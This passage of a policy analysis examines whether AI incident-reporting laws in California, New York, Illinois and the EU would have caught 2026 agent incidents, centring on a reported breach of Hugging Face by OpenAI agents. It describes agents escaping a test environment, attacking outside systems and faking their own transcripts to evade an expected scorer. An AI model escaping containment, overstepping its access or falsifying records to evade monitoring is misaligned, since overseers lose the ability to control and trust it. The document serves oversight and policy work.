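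One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that a duty to report every unauthorised action might make serious cases harder to find. The FDA receives more device reports than its staff can read with equal care, and AI developers could generate even more. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, software flagged 9.2 million of them. Even so, a state could add a category for break-ins into other people's systems without requiring developers to report every suspicious transcript.

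### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law, SB 53, was in force. One of the models was unreleased, but SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could be reportable only under the law's deception category.

Arnold and Llerena examined this category shortly after the breach and concluded that it arguably did not apply. A month later, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their findings from OpenAI's transcripts. The table compares those findings with what outsiders could tell in July. All four conditions must hold for the category to apply.

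| Condition | What outsiders could tell in July | What the August investigation added |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did | Agents had faked passages in some of their own transcripts |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable, because the agents had escaped from an isolated test environment | They wanted to get past a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts |
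| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably, because OpenAI was testing skill at cyberattacks, not deception | Little that changes the answer |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because the damage was limited | About 700 agents had joined the attack |

The August findings make the first two conditions look much easier to meet. As far as the investigators know, the scorer that the agents feared did not exist, so a lawyer could still ask whether anyone can subvert monitoring that is not there. But OpenAI needed the transcripts to find out what its agents had done, and faking parts of them seems close to what the legislators had in mind.

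The last condition, that the risk has "materially increased", is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena point out that greater skill at cyberattacks raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. They considered this breach far from one that could kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion in property. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. The law gives no baseline for judging the increase, so reasonable officials could disagree.

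California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That reading is defensible, because an incident that fails any one of the threshold's conditions does not qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

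The other incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. As far as the published accounts show, the intrusion into the Medicare portal, the visa applications and the false police tip injured nobody, and no model set out to deceive its developer in any of them.

### A test that needs the answers first

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the deception category gets the order of events wrong. A developer has to know whether its model deceived it, and whether catastrophic risk has increased, before it knows whether to report, but an outsider needs the report to judge either question. They think a reporting law should bring such facts to light instead of requiring developers to establish them before reporting.

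The Hugging Face case supports them. The best evidence of deception came from the outside investigators, who read transcripts that no official had seen and published their findings more than six weeks after the attack. If OpenAI had applied the test in July and concluded in good faith that its agents had not deceived it, California would have had no transcripts it could use to dispute that conclusion.

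New York and Illinois partly answer the objection, because their deadlines start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, even without proof. But that belief has to cover every condition, including the increase in catastrophic risk, and the developer still forms it. A company that investigates less will also have fewer facts on which to base a belief, and reporting laws should not reward that.

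Even a mandatory report would have left most questions unanswered. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape and how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected, but a date and a short statement would probably not have covered either.

California has since used other powers to get information. The state subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can demand far more than the four items in an incident report. But a prosecutor has to know that something happened before sending one, and in this case Hugging Face had itself announced the attack. The same powers would be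 of little use against an intrusion that the victim had not noticed and the developer had not disclosed.

### The EU's duty on developers of the largest models

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty and adds that the Commission has published a template for the reports. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as the FDA does for device manufacturers.

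The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one. As DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, it covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
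- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and the Act sets no billion-dollar threshold for damage. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the relevant terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized. California's thresholds are high but at least partly numerical, whereas a European developer has to decide for itself when harm to property becomes "serious".

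Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face breach meets this definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The wording supports that conclusion in at least two ways. Breaking into a company's servers could count as serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, the breach might also have infringed data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The word "indirectly" also supports reportability, since the harm need not follow immediately from what the model did.

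On the opposite reading, the breach was a near miss of something worse, and the definition does not cover near misses. A break-in that the victim detects and repairs within days may be a serious warning without having done serious harm. This one hurt nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could also point out that the definition refers to an AI "system", whereas Article 55 regulates models, and that one of the models in the breach had not been released.

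The broader reading seems better for a law meant to give early warning, but the text doesn't require it. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, but the company might have done so out of caution, so the disclosure doesn't settle which reading is right. Still, a regulator in Brussels learned of the same event that California placed below its threshold. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. An American official might one day learn about an American company's incident that way.

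### High-risk systems and whom to tell first

The EU's other reporting duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or which emergency calls to prioritize. Providers of these systems must promptly notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of the duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns in time to act.

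The European Commission originally expected this duty to apply from August 2026. But an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 depends on the rules for those systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

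Article 26(5) applies to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duty to report.

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and a patient dies because the system ranked a heart attack as minor. The service tells the system's provider first, then the authority, and the provider must send the authority its own report. This is parallel reporting with a fixed sequence. The authority gets an account from the people who saw what happened and does not have to wait for the provider to finish investigating.

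American hospitals do much the same after a device-related death but usually not after a serious injury, so the EU rule is stronger for injuries. It gives the provider the early notice needed to fix a fault without making the provider the authority's only source. Telling the provider first could do some harm if the provider used the extra time to persuade a customer that nothing reportable had happened. Requiring the customer to notify the provider and the authority at the same time would remove that opportunity with almost no drawback.

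Article 55 puts no similar duty on the users of general-purpose models, even though a company that runs an AI agent may notice misbehaviour that the model's developer never sees.

### How a federal rule could change the route

The three states' laws allow a federal rule to replace their own reporting systems. Each state's office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law, so a state could in effect make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it.

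The states differ over whether they would still hear about incidents:

| State | Would the state get its own copy? | Further condition on the federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not necessarily | None on copies or audits |
| New York | Yes, at the same time as federal authorities | None on audits |
| Illinois | Not necessarily | It must require independent audits |

New York's version is clearly better for keeping the state informed. Sending the state a copy is almost no burden for the developer, and the state does not have to rely on a federal agency to forward the report. In California, a developer that switched to a federal channel could legally stop reporting to the state office. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for models the government buys for defence or intelligence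 work.

### What victims, staff and researchers can do

Victims and users of AI systems can report directly in all three states. In California, members of the public can already file confidentially through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Direct reporting should work reasonably well for someone injured by a model its developer could not control, because that person knows about the injury and may know which product caused it.

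Public reporting works badly for the deception category. A member of the public has to explain why the event qualifies, but only the developer can normally see whether a model deceived the developer. When RubyGems' maintainers noticed suspicious activity in May, they could not have named the company behind it, let alone described what the company's agents had done to the company's monitoring. Outsiders can therefore almost never report under the one category that requires no physical harm or large-scale damage.

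The states also treat public reports as less important. Their offices must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. The annual summaries cover incidents that officials have reviewed, so a report that nobody opened would not be counted. That wastes much of the value of a second channel, because public reports could show a state which incidents developers had missed or withheld, but only if someone compares them with the developers' reports.

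Staff have better access to the facts. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency management agency. California doesn't list its Office of Emergency Services among the protected recipients, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. Large developers in both states must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

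These protections use the same high threshold as the definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an OpenAI safety engineer had wanted to tell California about the Hugging Face breach in July. If the breach was not reportable, OpenAI did not violate the reporting rule by keeping quiet about it. To be protected, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific danger on that scale, so a cautious engineer might well have said nothing. Engineers outside the safety team would have had to rely on general whistleblower law, as would everyone in New York, whose act contains no staff protections.

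The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) adds a route through auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow the law's safety requirements, including their own published procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that the developer missed. But the auditor gives its report to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy.

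Outside researchers have the least legal protection relative to what they know. They can use the public portals, but the staff protections cover only employees, and a visiting investigator from an organisation such as METR probably doesn't count as one. California bans contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing dangers, but that would not help an investigator who had signed a confidentiality agreement to get access. The people who found the most important evidence about the Hugging Face breach could publish it because OpenAI let them.

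In the EU, anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected violation of the AI Act, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer. But a complaint is an allegation that somebody broke the rules, and a person who finds strange traces on a server may not know whose agent left them or which rule it broke.

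## Proposals for routing AI incident reports

Most of the AI agent incidents of 2026 either fell below the thresholds in the reporting laws or were unclear cases, and proposals for better rules soon followed. Some would make developers report more. Others would create reporting channels that don't depend on developers, or would place outside observers in their offices. The proposals also differ over whether the agency that receives a report should be able to punish the company that sent it.

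### Wider duties for developers

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The table pairs each with a gap that the year's incidents exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the agent incidents happened there |
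| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could enter OpenAI only by invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | RubyGems' maintainers waited about four months for a likely answer |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI's transcripts were incomplete, and agents had faked parts of some |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia what it had found |
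| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | Anthropic began searching for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement |

Near misses would add the most reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful incidents. At that rate, a state that received reports of five harmful incidents a year could expect up to 1,500 near misses, few enough for a small office to read. But the number depends heavily on the definition of a near miss, and a loose definition could include many of the millions of transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged.

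Three federal agencies published a more workable definition in October. According to Hoefer, their guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, unless an attacker's instructions were the main cause. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

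The Hugging Face breach clearly fits this definition, and nobody has to decide whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". Hoefer thinks the visa applications probably fit too. "Significant" is still open to argument, and companies do take advantage of such ambiguity. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

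The federal guidance is voluntary, although the White House's AI task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately. A state could copy the definition into law and keep the stricter deadlines for cases where someone is in danger.

None of GovAI's seven headline recommendations is a duty to search for incidents, though slow discovery caused much of the delay in 2026, as with the false police tip. In August, OpenAI proposed something closer to such a duty, urging California to require developers to monitor their most capable models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). OpenAI had opposed the original law. Its proposal would also bind competitors that monitor less, so it may serve OpenAI's interests as well as safety.

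California published its own recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The announcement doesn't give a new reporting threshold or deadline. The shutdown power would be hard to use under the present rules, because developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, and the state can't stop a model it doesn't know is dangerous. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*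 (2026).

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI like nuclear power and aviation, with compulsory reporting of possible threats to national security. But the duty would begin only after deployment, so it would not have covered most of the 2026 cases, which happened while companies were training or testing their models.

### Channels that do not start with the developer

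Even better reports from developers give the regulator only the developers' account. In 2024 Dixon and Frase proposed adding voluntary reports, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All reports would go to an independent body and share a basic format, so that analysts could compare them. A separate agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, as transport safety boards do.

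Citizen reporting of AI incidents already exists on a small scale. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, about five per incident. The public submits media coverage and editors review it, so an incident no journalist has heard of is unlikely to appear. A second catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, also relies on media coverage but classifies harm differently. Matching the two lists would be laborious and would do little to show what both had missed, because they draw on the same news.

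Citizens would also have reported little about the agent incidents of 2026, since several victims had noticed nothing. The argument for other channels is much stronger for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and may therefore have no logs to search. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads between devices, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a worm like that, the model's developer might learn about it from the news.

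Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model. New York decides which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang object to this and would instead consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

Suppose an accounting firm rents an agent from a software company, which built it on an open model, and the agent deletes a client's records. The firm sees the damage and the software company has the logs, but the state laws put the duty to report on the model's developer, which doesn't know about the incident. If a rule required the software company to report and gave the accounting firm its own channel for reporting, regulators could learn what both of them know.

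Pesticide reporting in the United States already works in roughly this way. Wei and Heim's list of its sources includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. A system with so many parties can confuse people about whom to tell. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for environmental damage and railway accidents by taking every report itself and forwarding it to the right agency. An AI desk that worked the same way would help a victim who doesn't know whether to call the police, a cybersecurity agency or a state AI office.

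Outside researchers need a somewhat different channel because they often find flaws before any incident has happened. Wei and Heim cite Longpre and colleagues (2025) among recent work on how outsiders should disclose AI flaws. They suggest that such reports may need their own system, partly so that they aren't lost among product complaints. The software practice of publishing flaws after a deadline is hard to apply directly to AI, because a vendor can patch a security hole but an AI model's failures are probabilistic. If a trick gets a forbidden answer from a model 30 times in 100, and retraining cuts that to two in 100, researchers and developers may disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed.

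Outside accounts are also useful if agents tamper with the evidence. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. That makes a victim's own server records more valuable, although an agent that has broken in may be able to alter those too.

### Whether the receiver should also enforce

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features:

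- its goal, either learning or accountability
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the receiver does afterwards

Regulators usually run the systems that companies must report to, while agencies that can't punish anyone usually run the voluntary systems, which an industry can learn from.

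Both arrangements have some evidence behind them. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. NASA's aviation system is the best evidence for a receiver that can't punish. But when the Federal Railroad Administration later had NASA run a similar confidential system for close calls, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it didn't work.

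A neutral receiver is therefore not enough to make companies join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join than railroads, since the developers compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details. Pilots' and controllers' unions helped make aviation's voluntary systems work, but AI companies have almost no unions. One option would be to let engineers report to a neutral body, with protection from retaliation, whether or not their employer has joined.

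GovAI would make reporting near misses compulsory, while Wei and Heim describe a consensus that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. A state could do both by penalising people for hiding a near miss but not for having one. It would still need a way to find hidden near misses, which is a reason to send compulsory reports to an agency with inspection powers and voluntary reports to a body without them.

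Current practice is less orderly than the proposals. Illinois will send developers' reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency, so one of the first readers will be a prosecutor. The White House put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. His department doesn't regulate AI companies, but it may buy their models, so it isn't entirely neutral either.

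### Observers inside the developer

Outside observers in a developer's offices could hear about an incident before the company decides how to describe it. Anthropic has gone furthest toward this arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving access similar to an employee's to staff of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI followed in November with four groups of assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

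| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Six days, covering one period of under three weeks | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | The investigators | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors |
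| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic's categories of removable material include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a useful safeguard because readers can learn that someone who has seen the missing passage objects to its removal.

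Anthropic compares the observers to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a government and a bank can't ask them to leave. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff.

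Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which partly answer the objection about independence. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's record also counts in its favor. Its August report on OpenAI contradicted the simplest account of the attack, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR.

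The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a harsh report, and METR's staff know it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, listed reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks when he proposed the idea in September. But publishing an assessment is different from alerting an official. If METR learned of a break-in, a state office would need to hear about it within a week, not when the next assessment came out.

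A law could make these invited outsiders more like examiners by requiring developers to admit them, letting the state approve them, and requiring them to report serious incidents to the state. California already has parts of such a system. Newsom recently signed one act that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Matias and Zhang also ask for strong rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules will be awkward to apply while most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, have worked for them, or may want to work for them.

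### The case for telling the developer first

Developers have good reasons to want to hear about incidents first and investigate before telling anyone else. They hold evidence that nobody else has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A developer can also rerun the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. When an agent is still running, its operator may be the only party that can stop it within minutes.

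Haste also produces errors. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach contained an error even after 29 days. A report after one day might have contained more, and the experiments on withdrawn explanations suggest that officials would have gone on believing some of them after they were corrected.

A full account of how hundreds of agents escaped from a test and broke into a company could teach attackers to do the same. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that details which would let someone repeat an attack be shown only to people who need them for their work, can keep them secure, and have a role in the remedy.

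Finally, an agency may lack the expertise to use incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report's contributors illustrate how small the pool of experts is. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. A state that can't match the companies' salaries may have nobody who can judge the incident reports it receives.

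Developers can also warn each other without involving a regulator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how the agreement works in practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The events of July were not encouraging, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement, 11 days after the attack ended. If Anthropic received a private warning sooner, it doesn't seem to have prompted a search.

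### A short notice and then a full report

Most of these objections concern the explanation of an incident, which a first notice can leave out. The notice could cover when the event happened, when the developer found out, which outside systems the agent touched, whether the agent is still running, and what records the developer has preserved. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of phased reporting for severe AI incidents, so that officials can decide whether to respond while the developer investigates.

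According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a draft scheme called SAFE, from the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, sets out such a sequence. The table applies three of SAFE's deadlines to the Medicare breach, assuming they run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the breach.

| Step | Deadline | Date due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | Immediately | 12 August | 10 September |
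| File a confidential report | 4 business days | 18 August | No report known before 10 September |
| Publish preliminary findings | 30 days | 11 September | The prime minister announced the breach on 23 September |

SAFE would also have companies warn exposed customers within 72 hours and describe their repairs after 90 days. Its first step is its best feature, because the state laws don't require anyone to tell the victim. Services Australia could have started repairs four weeks sooner without knowing why the agent had broken in.

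Short notices would contain mistakes even if they left out causes, because companies can also get facts wrong, as OpenAI did about credentials. A law should therefore require corrections, which the American state laws leave optional. A notice should also separate what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to tell the agency that it had not yet examined whether the agent took credentials than to offer a reassurance.

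The concern about attackers has a similar answer, since a first notice doesn't have to describe the method. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* adds that any secrecy should be based on a specific risk and that someone should review it later. Without that review, a company could cite security for years to hide an embarrassing mistake.

A rule could avoid flooding an agency with reports by requiring immediate notice only of incidents that reach outside systems or defeat a safety control, and letting companies list lesser incidents quarterly. The FDA's hidden summaries show the risk of this approach, so officials would need to read a random sample of the underlying records.

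A lack of expertise is harder to remedy, and a reporting form can't fix it. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government body can run its own tests and recognise misbehaviour when it happens. Most American states have no comparable body, which is an argument for sending each report to a federal body with technical staff as well as to the state.

### Lawsuits and candour

A frank report can also become evidence. Hoefer notes that it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help another safety team. The federal guidance asks companies for this kind of record, including a root-cause analysis.

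California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). These two companies have disclosed more agent incidents than their competitors. They may have had more, but a lawyer at a company that has disclosed less could easily conclude that disclosing incidents is riskier than withholding them.

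So far the companies have not become noticeably more secretive. OpenAI, for example, announced its four assessors about a month after the subpoenas became public. The more likely effects are subtler and hard to observe, since engineers may stop writing down their suspicions, or lawyers may edit an explanation until it is accurate but uninformative.

Legal action can also encourage reporting if it mainly targets concealment. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company could be sued over weak safeguards whether or not it reports an incident, so such a suit raises the cost of both choices. A heavy extra penalty for hiding an incident would raise only the cost of not reporting.

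Suppose a developer finds that its agent has broken into a company's systems and the company hasn't noticed. There is a 10% chance that anyone else finds out, in which case the developer would face a $40 million lawsuit and a $1 million fine for not reporting. If it reports the break-in, it avoids the fine, but the chance of the lawsuit rises to 60% because the report is strong evidence against it.

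| Rule | Average cost of silence | Average cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $4.1 million | $24 million |
| Fines waived for prompt reports | $4.1 million | $24 million |
| Courts may not use the report, and the chance of a lawsuit returns to 10% | $4.1 million | $4 million |

Waiving fines gives the company no added reason to report here, since a company that reports on time wouldn't be fined anyway. Barring the report as evidence in lawsuits is just enough to make reporting worthwhile. Plaintiffs could still sue, but they would need other evidence. Congress did something similar when it barred most use of hospitals' medical device reports in private lawsuits.

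How much accountability the safe harbour removes depends on how many developers would have disclosed their incidents anyway. If all the developers in 20 such incidents would otherwise have kept quiet, about two would face lawsuits with or without the safe harbour, so the regulator gains 20 reports and victims lose almost nothing. If ten would have disclosed anyway to protect their reputations, six of those ten would face lawsuits without the safe harbour, as would one of the ten that stayed silent. The safe harbour reduces that total from seven to two, so the regulator gains ten reports and five victims lose a case they could have brought.

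A requirement to tell the victim would reduce that loss, since a company that knows about a break-in can search its own servers for evidence. It would also make lawsuits more likely again, which would weaken the reason to report. Lawmakers can't fully avoid this conflict, but it would be wrong to protect the facts of what an agent did to someone else merely to get the developer's analysis of why the agent did it.

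A reasonable rule would keep the company's analysis of the cause from the courts but give them access to the logs, dates and list of affected systems.

Exclusions could further limit the drawbacks of a safe harbour for AI incident reports. NASA's waiver never covered crimes or accidents, and an AI safe harbour could leave out recklessness, knowingly false statements and incidents the regulator had already heard about from someone else. Each exclusion gives a company's lawyers another reason to hesitate before reporting, so a short, clear list would work better than a thorough one.

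IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests liability safe harbours and a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A company that had paid $50 million and got back $10 million a year would have a continuing reason to cooperate. But someone would have to judge its good faith, which again requires a way to find out what it didn't report.

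GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right because nobody has measured how AI companies respond to such protection. To learn anything from the pilot, the state would need a count of incidents that doesn't come from the companies' reports. Embedded evaluators could provide one by searching a random sample of each developer's logs for incidents, before and during the pilot, and checking how many of those incidents the developer had reported to the state.
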